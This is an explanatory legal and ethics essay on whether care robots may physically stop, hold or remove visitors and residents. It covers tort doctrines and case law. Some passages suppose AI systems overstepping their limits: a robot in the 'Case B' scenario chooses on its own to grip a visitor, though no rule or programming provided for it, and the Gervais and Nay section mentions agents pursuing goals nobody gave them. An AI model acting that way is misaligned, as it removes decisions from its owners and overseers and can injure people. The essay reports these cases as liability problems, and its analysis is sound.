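# When a Care Robot May Physically Stop People It Does Not Work For

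## Whom a care robot answers to and whom it might stop

A care robot is a mobile machine that helps look after people in a hospital, care home or private house and can touch them. Hobbit, which the law professor Valarie Blake describes in *Regulating Care Robots* (2020), is a typical simple model. It has a screen and movable arms on wheels, and it can help people up, remind them about medicine, fetch things and alert the family after a fall. Such a machine will eventually be present when somebody breaks a safety rule or walks toward danger. This raises the questions of whether it may touch that person, stand in their way, hold them or take them out of the room, and whether it matters that they never agreed to deal with a robot.

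The question has become practical because households can now buy robots with some physical strength. The company 1X began selling its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 for $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, give its weight as 66 pounds (30 kg) and say it can lift more than 150 pounds (68 kg) and carry 55 pounds (25 kg). They also list opening doors for guests among the things it does from the first day, so it meets people other than its owner.

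Lifting figures overstate what a robot could do to someone who resists. 1X's specification sheet, *NEO*, lists an arm payload of 18 pounds (8 kg), and a fit visitor could probably push the 30 kg robot over. The Chinese company Unitree sells a larger humanoid, the H2, on enquiry. It is 182 cm tall and weighs about 70 kg, but Unitree gives the H2 Plus version a rated arm payload of 7 kg and a peak of 15 kg. None of these machines could carry a struggling adult down a corridor. But many people in a care home are frail, and holding a frail person's wrist or blocking their way through a doorway takes far less strength than carrying them.

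Machines designed to lift patients are stronger, though still experimental. At a competition in a Beijing retirement community in 2026, a two-armed robot put its arms around a person on a mock care bed, lifted them and set them down on a chair. Its maker's founder told Beijing Daily that it was still a prototype and could lift up to 90 kg (*人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”*, 2026). In *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid called AIREC moved a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention. AIREC's joints limit it to about 35 kg, the weight of a child.

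While training the control software in simulation, Miller and colleagues pushed the simulated patient's chest at random moments to imitate spasms and tremors, with a force of 300 to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kg. The software learned to carry the patient differently, with the robot's left hand over the patient's shoulder and the patient's body drawn in against its torso, although nobody had rewarded it for a tighter hold. This hold suits a patient with spasms, but a patient who has changed their mind and wants to get down would be held just as tightly. A push against the robot's arms is not enough on its own to distinguish a spasm from an attempt to get free.

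### Principals and third parties

A care robot's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on, such as the hospital, the family, or the resident who hired it. A third party is anyone else the robot meets, such as a visitor, another resident, an electrician from an outside firm, or a burglar.

A patient may be the robot's principal or a third party. Blake assumes that a health-care provider prescribes the robot, and sets aside robots that people buy for private use because those may raise different legal issues. On that assumption, if a hospital puts a robot on a ward and sets its rules, the hospital is the principal and the patient is a third party, however much time the robot spends looking after them. Someone who buys the same model for their own flat is its principal.

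Private homes are messier. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Brenda and Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire. Brenda wrote to a robotics professor to ask for help, and a university laboratory supplied a slim wheeled robot. Brian, who has a brain injury and dementia, is the one it prompts to exercise, eat lunch and drink water. The robot asks him whether he wants to exercise and waits for a yes or a no, so on that point it acts on his instructions. Suppose Brenda could tell it to keep him in the flat when he wanted to go out. She would then be the principal and he the third party, in his own living room. (This particular robot, which some people have likened to a coat rack, could not do much about it.)

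A robot's presence in someone's home also does not show that they wanted it there. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a review of the ethics literature, quotes a warning from Ienca and colleagues about relatives who, to save themselves time and work, force a robot on a patient with capacity, the legal and mental ability to make the decision for themselves. Robots that smile, or hesitate before they move, trigger social instincts that people have for one another, and Berzuk (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, questions whether anyone can give properly informed consent to being influenced in this way.

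Visitors and passers-by have typically not consented to anything, and some will not have noticed the robot. In a street study, *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), most people walked past the robot without seeing it. An animated flag on a pole hardly helped, but a sound drew more glances. Many of these people were commuters in a hurry, and a visitor in a quiet corridor would surely notice more. Still, a person's first interaction with a care robot could be when it moves to stop them.

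Research on how people and robots interact offers limited guidance on this question. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) point out in *When Exceptions are the Norm* that the field largely studies one person with one robot and measures fairly simple preferences. For instance, people prefer a robot to approach them from the front, not from behind. But that preference stops mattering if the robot comes from behind to push someone out of the path of a car. The person has not agreed to the push but presumably would have, given time to answer. Much of the dispute is about how far this reasoning applies to other situations.

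### The steps, from speaking to removing

Physical enforcement means using the robot's body to make someone follow a rule, by blocking, touching, holding or removing them. A robot usually has milder things to try before that. In rough order of how much they intrude on the person, the steps are:

1. **Speaking.** The robot states the rule or warns of the danger.
2. **Calling staff.** It alerts a human who can come and deal with the matter.
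3. **Locking a door.** It closes off a route, directly or through the building's locks.
4. **Standing in the way.** It puts its body between the person and the place they are heading for.
5. **A guiding touch.** It lays a hand on an arm or a back, lightly enough for the person to shrug it off.
6. **Taking an object.** It takes away the thing that makes the situation dangerous.
7. **Holding.** It grips or encloses the person so that they cannot move freely.
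8. **Removing.** It moves the person somewhere else against their will.

Speaking, calling staff and locking a door fall short of physical enforcement because they involve neither contact nor the use of the robot's body as a barrier. Standing in the way involves no contact as long as the person does not walk into the robot, but this is hard to rely on when the person has poor balance. According to the Associated Press story, humanoids can endanger people with limited mobility just by tripping and falling. Taking an object is a borderline case, because a robot can pick a lighter off a table without touching anyone but can hardly take it from a closed hand without contact.

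Restraint means immobilising a person or reducing their ability to move freely, by hand, device or machine. An action without physical contact can still be serious, since a locked door may restrict someone's movement more completely than a hand on their sleeve.

Designs and studies of care robots have mostly been limited to robots that speak and call staff. The reference scenario in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes must follow a strict diet and a training programme. The robot guides and encourages them. If the exercises cause a physical problem, it tells the patient that the session is suspended, and it passes information to staff. It does not physically stop a patient from eating cake.

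People who watch robots intervene seem to approve of even spoken interventions only within limits. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) describes a study using four videos of acted conflicts in which a robot mediated between patients and their caregivers. Participants thought the robot was right to make sure the patient followed safety requirements. In the other videos, they found it judgmental and commanding, and would have preferred it to discreetly alert the caregiver, who would handle the rest. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) had similar views. One, commenting on robots that help patients into bed, wanted human oversight at all times, "ensuring staff can intervene if needed".

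Calling someone works only when staff are near. Institutions are interested in care robots largely because they are short of staff, so calling someone is likely to be least effective in the places that want robots most. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, expected commercial pressure to push toward robots that supervise people by themselves while carers stay away for longer.

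Their chapter then covers most of the list. They imagine a robot that first warns an elderly person, then gets between them and a gas stove, takes matches out of their hands, or gently restrains them. If a robot could stop someone from walking into heavy traffic, it is hard to say that it should not. But it is a small step from there to a robot that takes away a child's doughnuts to prevent obesity, or an older woman's bottle in case she gets drunk and falls. Sharkey and Sharkey call this a "slippery slope toward authoritarian robotics". They add that human carers must follow legal procedures to restrict someone's liberty, and that a robot keeping a person out of certain places could amount to imprisonment at home without any such process.

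Letting a robot use force to keep someone out of traffic need not lead to letting it use force to keep someone from eating doughnuts, since a rule could permit the first and forbid the second. But "prevent harm" can't be that rule, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

### Four cases in a care home

Four situations illustrate the differences. In each, a care home owns the robot and sets its rules, so the home is the principal. The robot can speak, call staff, work the door locks and use its arms. Staff are in the building but not in the room.

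**Case A.** A visitor lights a cigarette beside an oxygen supply.

**Case B.** A visitor is about to strike a resident.

**Case C.** A visitor refuses to leave after visiting hours.

**Case D.** A resident with dementia, who is not the robot's principal, heads for an unguarded stairwell.

In case A the danger is a fire, which could hurt everyone nearby, including the visitor. Putting out the cigarette would end the danger, and there may be time for the robot to say a sentence or two first. In case B there is hardly time for a word, and staff would arrive only after the blow had landed. The robot therefore can't always take the listed steps in order, since doing so here would be useless to the resident. In case C the visitor threatens nobody. An order to leave rests only on the home's rule and its control of its own building, and there is no hurry for staff to arrive.

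In Case D, unlike in the other cases, the person the robot would stop is also the person it would protect. It is also the only one of the cases with a history in the literature. Sharkey and Sharkey mention an elder heading toward basement stairs, and *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) suggests that students discuss whether a robot should prevent an elderly person from walking around the house at some risk of falling. Most people would let a competent adult take that risk. If the resident has dementia, much depends on how far the illness has progressed and whether the resident understands at that moment what a stairwell is.

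Sharkey and Sharkey illustrate how much can depend on such facts with the example of an elderly person who opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. It would be quite wrong for a carer to spring on the person and restrain them, unless doctors had diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies, in which case it might be a duty. The person's hand moves toward the drawer in the same way in both cases, so whatever decides whether to restrain them needs information that a camera can't provide. The legal answers to cases A to D also depend on such facts, through defences such as consent and necessity.

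### Autonomous action and remote operation

A robot acts autonomously when its software determines its actions from sensor data. Under remote operation, a person elsewhere watches through the robot's cameras and steers it. The two can look the same from across the room.

NEO can work either way. According to 1X, the robot's own AI model handles tasks it has learned, a company employee called an Expert can supervise it remotely for tasks it does not know, and owners can pilot it themselves through a phone app and a virtual-reality device. In practice, human operators seem to do much of the work. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an October article in the Russian technology magazine Computerra, reported that the robot on sale works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

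When someone operates the robot remotely, a person decides to grab a visitor's arm and can explain why afterwards. That person may be the owner, who steers NEO from a phone and is its principal, or an Expert, who works for the manufacturer and may know nothing about the household beyond what the cameras show. Experts also work at scheduled times, which suits laundry but would not help in case B.

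In 2012, Sharkey and Sharkey judged the two modes differently. A person controlling a robot would clearly be irresponsible to let an elderly person walk into traffic. But they doubted whether anyone could trust an autonomous robot's sensors and software to recognise danger. Robots followed well-specified rules, they wrote, but were poor at reading a social situation or guessing what a person intended, and programmers could never list enough dangers in advance. NEO now uses a large language model to interpret speech and what it sees, so the point about lists of rules no longer holds up well. Their doubt about trusting a robot to recognise danger is still relevant, and only tests of current models can settle it.

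Some robot behaviour fits neither description. When AIREC lifted its mannequin, the physical robot replayed movements that software had worked out in simulation, without adjusting to the mannequin. Neither a person nor the robot was making decisions during the lift. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of control is in use, and a visitor whose arm is held by a robot would know even less. Landymore (2026), in *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, could not establish whether the machine in Unitree's promotional video was acting by itself, under remote control or from a script.

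Court decisions, statutes and hospital rules show what a human carer or guard may do to another person, but they apply to robots only by analogy, except where a bill mentions robots. Injury records and force measurements show how holding people hurts them, but a robot may hold differently from a nurse, and a painless hold can still be unlawful. Experiments show what people tolerate, surveys show what they say they would accept, and tests of current machines show what robots do when given the chance, but none of these can establish what a robot has a right to do.

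## When contact by a robot is battery or false imprisonment

If a care robot grabs a visitor or shuts them in a room, the visitor can sue for battery or false imprisonment. Battery is intentionally causing harmful or offensive contact with a person who has not consented, and false imprisonment is intentionally confining a person without lawful authority. Judges developed both civil wrongs for disputes between people, and both depend on someone's intent, which is the main difficulty when a machine acts.

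American courts usually take the definitions from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. In April the institute announced its Third Restatement volume on these wrongs in *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available* (2026). The Third Restatement will replace the Second, from 1965, only when the whole series is complete. For now most of the case law is based on the Second, which American courts have widely adopted or cited, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*.

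### Why a harmless touch can be battery

Under the Second Restatement, a person commits battery if they act intending to cause a harmful or offensive contact, or to make someone fear an imminent one, and such a contact follows. The test for offensiveness, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts*, is whether the contact offends "a reasonable sense of personal dignity". If a robot painlessly holds a visitor's wrist for five seconds, the visitor has a claim if a reasonable person would find it an affront. A court can award at least nominal damages without proof of physical or emotional harm.

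Good intentions are not enough to avoid liability. In a draft of the new volume, the American Law Institute (2015) gives the example of a practical joker who is liable despite honestly but foolishly expecting the victim to be amused. A hospital that only wanted to keep a visitor safe has a better motive, but it still needs a recognised defence, such as consent or necessity.

It also makes no difference that a motor did the touching. The First Restatement already covered anyone whose act "directly or indirectly" causes the contact. St. Thomas University (2017) reprints that rule for new law students with *Garratt v. Dailey*, where the alleged battery was moving a chair.

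English law starts from a broader rule, that any touching, however slight, may be battery, but it makes an exception for contact that people generally accept in daily life. Lord Justice Robert Goff set out both in *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), where a police officer with no power to detain a woman took hold of her to caution her about prostitution. The woman resisted and injured the officer, and the court quashed the woman's conviction. The exception covers jostling in a supermarket and a tap on the shoulder to get someone's attention. It does not cover gripping an arm to restrain someone, and even tapping can become unlawful if it continues after the person has obviously chosen to ignore it.

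The exception probably covers a robot that taps a visitor's sleeve and points to the no-smoking sign, provided people accept a tap from a robot as they would from a nurse. It no longer applies if the robot keeps hold of the sleeve.

The English High Court applied the distinction in *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023). Marland found his partner, very drunk, walking along a busy road in the dark. He took her by both shoulders and moved her toward his car, six feet away, although he knew she did not want to go. When he let go, she fell. He said he had been worried about her safety, but the High Court upheld his conviction. The judge accepted that it might be lawful to override someone's refusal to stop them from jumping off a high building, for example, but noted that Marland had not been steering his partner out of the path of a car. *Marland* and *Collins* were both criminal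 appeals, but the civil wrong uses the same idea of contact.

In Case D, if the resident has capacity, a robot that takes them by the shoulders and turns them away from the unguarded stairwell is doing roughly what Marland did. The judge distinguished an earlier case in which a police officer took a drunk woman's arm to steady her on steep garden steps. The court had found that lawful, but the magistrates in that case had accepted that the officer did not hold her against her will. So a robot may offer an arm for the resident to take on the stairs.

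Taking something out of a person's hand also counts as contact. The leading American case is the Texas Supreme Court's *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.* (1967). Fisher was standing in a buffet line when the manager of the hotel's club snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club would not serve him because he was Black. The court held that this was battery even though the manager never touched Fisher's body, because people regard clothing, a cane or anything in a person's grasp as part of the person. Fisher received $400 for the humiliation and $500 in punitive damages.

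In case A, a robot that takes the burning cigarette from the visitor's fingers has therefore touched the visitor. The same reasoning presumably extends to an occupied wheelchair, so a robot could commit battery by wheeling a resident back to their room against their will. The Texas court stressed the offensive manner of the snatching, so taking the cigarette gently, with an explanation, would be easier to defend.

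### When standing in the way becomes confinement

Under the Second Restatement, a person commits false imprisonment by intentionally confining someone completely within fixed boundaries, if the confined person knows of the confinement or is harmed by it. Blocking someone in one direction is not enough. English judges reached the same result in *Bird v Jones* (1845), where the police stopped a man from going forward across a bridge but left him free to turn back. A robot parked across a corridor therefore does not imprison someone who can leave by the other end. It may well imprison someone in a dead-end corridor, or in a bedroom whose only doorway it blocks.

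Confining someone for a few seconds is enough for false imprisonment. The Law Gazette's *Walker v Commissioner of the Police of the Metropolis* reports a 2014 appeal by a man who was blocked in a doorway by a police officer telling him to calm down. The officer did not touch him, had not arrested him, and wanted only to make enquiries. The trial judge thought the episode trivial and justified. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that an ordinary citizen may not confine someone in a doorway, for however short a time. It awarded £5. Few people would find it worth suing for that amount, but a hospital whose robots blocked people this way every day would be repeatedly breaking the law.

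A robot can also confine someone without blocking their way. In *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020), a man had been under an unlawful night curfew for 891 days. He wore an electronic tag and faced a fine or prison if he went out. He could physically leave, and sometimes did, but the UK Supreme Court held that he was imprisoned whenever he stayed in because of the order, and upheld damages of £4,000. A person is imprisoned when someone else makes them stay in a place, whether by barriers, guards or threats. The Third Restatement also defines confinement more broadly than the Second, and includes confinement by a mere assertion of legal authority. So a robot may confine a visitor just by telling them that they are under arrest until security arrives.

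The United States and England differ on people who do not know they are confined. A resident with dementia may never realise that the robot always turns up between them and the front door. Under the Second Restatement, that resident has no claim unless the confinement harms them. In England, the House of Lords said in *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988) that a person can be falsely imprisoned without knowing it.

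### Whose intention counts

Under the Restatement, a person intends a contact if they act with the purpose of causing it or know that it is substantially certain to result from what they do. Knowing of a risk, even a large one, is not intent, though it may be negligence, which is the failure to take reasonable care.

Intent is easiest to establish when a person operates the robot remotely. If the owner of a NEO steers its hand onto an electrician's arm, the owner intends the contact, and the robot is legally a tool. If one of 1X's remote Experts does so in the course of their work, the Expert is liable, and so is the employer under *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in doing their jobs. An operator who hits the electrician by accident is at most negligent. An operator who tells an autonomous robot "don't let him leave" intends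 the confinement, whatever method the robot uses. Whether they also intend a grip on the arm depends on what they know about how the robot carries out such orders.

In *Fisher*, the hotel had to pay even punitive damages for what its manager did, although the jury found that it had neither authorised nor approved his act. It was liable because he held a managerial post and was acting within his job, trying to enforce the club's rules. For a lower-ranking employee, Texas law would have required more, such as proof that the employer authorised the act or was reckless in employing someone unfit.

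A hospital that writes a rule for its robots usually has no particular visitor in mind. Suppose it sets a robot to hold anyone who tries to enter the medicine store. Battery fits these facts because the hospital wants the contact to happen whenever someone tries the door. A court could fairly call that a purpose, even though the hospital doesn't know who the person will be.

Suppose instead that the robot is instructed only to keep visitors safe, and that the incident log shows it gripping someone about once a month. The hospital knows this will happen again, but not to whom. In its 2010 volume on physical harm, the American Law Institute recommended limiting intent based on substantial certainty to cases where the actor knows that a particular person, or someone in a small group in a limited area, will be harmed. Without that limit, any company that built enough bridges would be treated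 as intending the deaths of some of its workers. The twenty residents of one ward might be a small enough group, but a year's visitors to a large hospital probably are not. Those visitors would have to argue that the hospital was negligent to keep using the robot.

Aviation offers a precedent for putting this liability on the hospital. American courts have generally held airlines, not autopilot makers, liable for accidents involving autopilots, partly because pilots have a duty to watch the system and override it. A hospital could likewise employ someone to watch its robots. An injured visitor could then sue that person too, and the hospital would be liable as the employer, but the watcher may not prevent many injuries. In GE's interview *Robot Law* (2016), the law professor Michael Froomkin imagines eight robot guards in a shopping mall and one man watching eight screens, "bored out of his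 mind", who takes the blame when something happens.

Claims against the maker generally belong to product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. A product may be defective because of a manufacturing fault, its design, or inadequate warnings. A grip with no force limit might count as a design defect, as might software that can't distinguish a spasm from a struggle. Courts commonly judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Battery by the maker is much harder to show, because a company that sells a holding function knows that customers will use it on people but doesn't know which people, or whether the customers will have a lawful reason.

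Makers may also argue that they could not have foreseen what an autonomous system would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defense misallocates responsibility when only the precise chain of events is novel or obscure. That seems right for care robots. A maker that gives a mobile robot a strong hand and lets a language model control it can foresee that the hand will some day grip a person, even if nobody could have predicted the sentence that triggered it.

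Negligence and product liability mostly compensate injuries. A visitor whom the robot held painlessly for two minutes in front of their family has suffered an indignity, which battery is meant to address. If the visitor can't show that some person intended the contact, they may have no claim.

### When the robot chose the contact itself

This gap is widest when no human decided anything. In case B, a visitor is about to strike a resident. If no operator is watching, the home's rules do not mention holding people, and the maker never programmed a hold, the robot's model may still select that action by itself, and the robot catches the visitor's arm. *Respondeat superior* does not help the visitor, since no employee has done anything wrong.

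The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, regard an AI program as an agent that acts on behalf of people and creates risks but has no intentions of its own. They argue that the people and companies who design and use the program should be responsible for what it does, as principals are for human agents. In their view, courts should use one of two methods they already apply to people and corporations, rather than look for a mental state inside the program. Courts could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program behaved reasonably.

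Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers actual states of mind at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that the words were threatening, since a stricter rule would frighten people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. This is convincing about the robot, but the care home can still be frightened. If it responds to strict liability by switching off the robot's arms, the robot can't stop the resident in case B from being hit.

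Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, not to bodily contact. For a painless hold, their two methods give opposite results. If a court ascribes intentions to the robot, a robot that closed its hand around a visitor's arm intended to do so, and the care home is liable for battery unless it has a defence. If the court instead asks whether the home or the maker acted reasonably, the visitor must prove that one of them was careless, and will usually need an injury as well. Ayres and Balkin prefer the reasonableness method for defamation by a chatbot, which they compare to a defectively designed product. But they write that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. A nurse who grabbed the visitor would have to justify the grab even if the home had trained her carefully, so on their own principle the home should have to justify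 the robot's grab too. Ascribing intention is therefore the better method for robots that touch people.

It would be a new rule, however. Ayres and Balkin describe it as existing law, and write that actors who injure others "are presumed to have intended the consequences of their actions". But the Restatement comment they cite covers only an actor who *knows* that the consequences are certain or substantially certain, a much stricter standard than foreseeability.

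Others dispute that AI systems lack intentions, or at least that the law must treat them that way. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies that nobody had given them. They propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. A robot that warned the visitor, moved closer and then caught the visitor's arm would presumably look more intentional under such a test than one whose gripper closed at random. In practice, the test would often produce the same result as ascribed intention, but with more issues to litigate.

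*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. A care robot designed this way would refuse an order to grab someone when the grab would be a battery. This could prevent the contact, whereas liability only compensates the person afterwards, but the robot would have to judge whether the person consents and whether any defence applies. The decision in *Marland* depended on exactly such facts, and the man in that case got them wrong.

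A more basic objection is that there may be nobody to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, and even idols and rivers with legal personality, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. This is a serious problem for software on the internet, but a robot in a care home has an owner who is generally easy to find.

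### When the person may resist or damage the robot

Someone whom a robot holds unlawfully may resist without waiting for a court to rule. The woman in *Collins v Wilcock* was entitled to resist because the officer had no right to hold her. But the resistance must be proportionate. In *Walker*, the officer had falsely imprisoned the man in the doorway, but the trial judge found that the man responded disproportionately when he shoved the officer hard in the chest, fought him and bit him. The Court of Appeal left that finding in place.

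*Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (Froomkin and Colangelo, 2015) applies the ordinary rule that a person may use force in reasonable proportion to the harm that threatens them. Because a robot is property, and the law values a human body far above property, force that would be excessive against a human guard can be reasonable against a robot. If a robot had been blocking Walker's doorway, the same shove would have injured nobody. The owner might claim for damage to the robot, and self-defence would be the answer to that claim.

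People have less latitude to use force against a robot when nobody's safety is at stake. In *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a summary of their work for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Froomkin and Colangelo explain that a person protecting only property should not destroy more value than they save, as far as they can judge in a hurry. They worry that this rule would encourage manufacturers to make robots look expensive. Danger to bystanders also counts, which is why shooting down a drone over a city is almost never reasonable. In a care home, a visitor who tips over a robot while it is carrying a resident will struggle to justify it, because the resident is a bystander too.

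Froomkin and Colangelo expect people to damage robots too readily, because nobody can tell by looking what an unfamiliar robot can do, and courts will tend to excuse an understandable mistake. They suggest banning armed robots and putting warning marks, lights and a registered identification number on every mobile robot. The marks would mainly be for disclosing cameras and other sensors. For a care robot, the useful information would be whether it can grip a person and who owns it.

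In *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, the roboticists Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) try to turn this law into design advice. They reduce American self-defence law to a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportionate response. They argue that courts should find fear of a robot reasonable more readily than fear of a person, because robots are new to most people and there are no settled conventions for how they behave.

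Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with invented scenarios in which a robot follows accepted rules of navigation and still frightens someone. One robot keeps a polite, constant distance behind a person walking home alone at night, then speeds up to overtake. Another bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down. Its designers consider this safe, but the startled person finds it sinister. Zhu and colleagues think that either person could be justified in damaging the robot. They recommend that companies announce publicly that a person's physical well-being always comes before the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed. They also want technical standards to cover bystanders who are neither users nor experts.

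Zhu and colleagues leave out caregiving robots because people who come close to them can be expected to have training or to know the machine well. That is true of nurses, but not of an electrician on a first visit or a resident with dementia who may not recognize the robot each morning. Their summary of the law is also narrower than the Second Restatement, which allows reasonable force against offensive contact as well as physical harm. In case C, a visitor whose sleeve the robot has caught may pull free even without fearing injury, but may not kick the robot once it has let go.

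For many residents the right to resist is worth little, because they are too weak to break a robot's hold.

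## Legal defences for touching or holding someone without consent

A hospital or care home whose robot grips a visitor's arm is not liable if it can prove a defence, also called a privilege. The defences are consent, defence of another person, defence of property, necessity, and the care of people who lack capacity. Each has its own conditions and permits a different amount of force. Judges developed them mostly for people who were present and could see what was happening, so it is unclear whether an owner may rely on what a robot perceived.

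Some contact is too slight to need a defence. In *Wishnatsky v. Huey* (1998), which Open Casebook reprints, a paralegal walked in without knocking on a North Dakota government lawyer's private conversation. The lawyer pushed the door shut, which pushed the paralegal back into the hall. The court thought this rude, but held that such momentary and indirect contact would not offend an ordinary person. A robot that closes a door on a visitor who is barging in probably needs no defence either, provided it doesn't trap the visitor's fingers.

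### Consent and the sign at the door

Someone who consents to a contact cannot sue over it. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter of an American casebook, reprints the Second Restatement's conditions for consent. The person must have the capacity to consent, or someone with the legal power to consent for them must do so. Consent covers only the conduct they agreed to or conduct that is substantially the same, and they may limit it to a time or place. It normally ends when they withdraw it.

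A hospital might hope to get consent from a notice at the entrance saying that robots may hold visitors who break safety rules. The best precedent is *O'Brien v. Cunard* (1891). The surgeon on a ship to Boston was checking about 200 women for vaccination marks, and notices about vaccination hung around the ship in several languages. One of the women, Mary O'Brien, told him she had already been vaccinated, but she held up her arm when he said she should be vaccinated again. The Massachusetts court held that he could rely on her behaviour, whatever she privately felt.

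But O'Brien did more than walk past a notice. Under the Restatement, words, conduct or silence count as agreement if a reasonable person would understand them that way. An honest but unreasonable belief that someone agreed is not enough. Coming in to see a relative is weak evidence of agreeing to a robot's grip, particularly since many visitors won't read the sign. The hospital has an even bigger problem because visitors can withdraw their consent. A robot holds people who are trying to get away, and a visitor who pulls back and shouts "let go" has withdrawn whatever they agreed to at the door. A sign therefore does not give the hospital consent to hold visitors, though it may cover a tap on the sleeve.

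*O'Brien* is also a weaker precedent than it looks. CALI quotes two legal scholars, Jody Armour and Ann Shalleck, whose accounts of the trial record differ from the court's. O'Brien was 17, the only way out led up a staircase past the surgeon and two stewards, and nobody could go through the door without the surgeon's order. Shalleck concludes that the surgeon could not reasonably have thought that O'Brien consented freely. Similarly, a resident who holds out an arm to a robot blocking the only doorway may not be consenting freely.

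The setting affects what contact people have accepted. In *Vosburg v. Putney*, also from 1891, one Wisconsin schoolboy kicked another in class, and the court said it would have hesitated to call the same kick unlawful in the playground. Similarly, a resident who lets a robot put its hands on her hips during physiotherapy has not thereby agreed to let it do so at the front door.

### Defending another person

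Anyone may use reasonable force to protect someone else from an attack. In most American states, the defender has the same rights as the person under attack. The threat must be imminent, the defender must reasonably perceive it, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. The right ends when the attacker gives up, so a robot that has stopped a visitor's blow can't keep holding the visitor as punishment.

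The danger does not have to be real. In *McMurrey Corp. v. Yawn* (1940), a man guarding a Texas oil lease had heard that a former employee was threatening to kill him. He took a shotgun and went to find the man, saw him reach toward his waist, and shot him dead, but the man had no gun. A jury found against the guard's employers, but the appeal court sent the case back because the trial judge had not explained that apparent danger, judged from the guard's standpoint, was enough. English civil courts also excuse mistakes, but only reasonable ones. The House of Lords confirmed this in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), a case in which a police officer had shot dead an unarmed man during a raid. In an English criminal trial, an honest mistake can be enough even if it was unreasonable.

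The requirement that force be proportionate may turn out to be stricter for a robot than for a nurse. A nurse who steps between a visitor and a resident may get hurt, and nobody expects her to take a punch. A robot can withstand one, so if it has the time and room to block the visitor with its body, its owner will find it harder to show that it needed to grip the visitor.

Defensive force sometimes hits the wrong person. *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) gives the example of a man who fires at a murderous attacker and hits a bystander who suddenly appears. He is not liable unless he should have realised that the risk to others was too great, given the danger he was in. If the robot in case B knocks over a second resident while reaching for the visitor's arm, the home's liability would depend partly on how crowded the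 room was and how fast the arm moved.

### Removing visitors and protecting property

The Second Restatement lets the possessor of land or goods use reasonable force against an intrusion, but not force likely to cause death or serious injury. The possessor must reasonably believe that only force will stop the intrusion. They must first ask the intruder to stop, unless asking would be useless or substantial harm would happen before they could ask. If the intruder threatens no harm to anyone or anything, Bohlen and Burns allow only the mildest force, unless more is needed to overcome resistance.

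A visitor whose permission has just ended is not yet an intruder. In *Robson v Hallett* (1967), a householder told a police sergeant to leave, and the English court held that the sergeant was still there lawfully while he was on his way out. A robot that says "visiting hours are over" must therefore give the visitor time to find their coat and say goodbye. (NHS hospitals have a separate statutory power to remove people.)

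Some visitors cannot safely leave. In *Depue v. Flatau*, a Minnesota court held hosts liable for making a guest leave after he became too ill to travel. A robot that moves people has to be able to tell whether a visitor who sits slumped in a chair at closing time and doesn't answer is being stubborn or having a stroke.

Using force to protect the robot itself is also only defence of property. Self-defence protects people, and a robot belongs to its owner, like the wheelchair it pushes. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) uses "robot self-defense" to mean force that protects "a person in the robot's care". It excludes robots that defend only themselves, because a robot can be repaired or replaced. A visitor who kicks the robot may leave the hospital with a repair bill. The hospital may ask the visitor to stop and then use mild force, but force will seldom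 be necessary, since the robot can back away and its cameras can record who did the damage.

A care robot's high price does not justify using more force to protect it. In *State v. Beckham* (1924), a Missouri court held a man guilty of manslaughter because the spring gun protecting his soft-drink stand had killed a 17-year-old burglar. The stand contained goods worth less than six dollars. A care robot costs far more, but Bohlen and Burns argue that no mere property interest can equal the interest in life and limb. If the robot is carrying a resident, an attack on it endangers a person, and defence of others applies for as long as the danger lasts. If a visitor is hitting the robot to break an unlawful hold, the hospital has no defence if the robot tightens its grip.

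### Necessity

Necessity is a defence for harming someone, even someone who has done nothing wrong, to prevent a greater and imminent harm. American courts distinguish public from private necessity, mainly to decide who pays for the harm.

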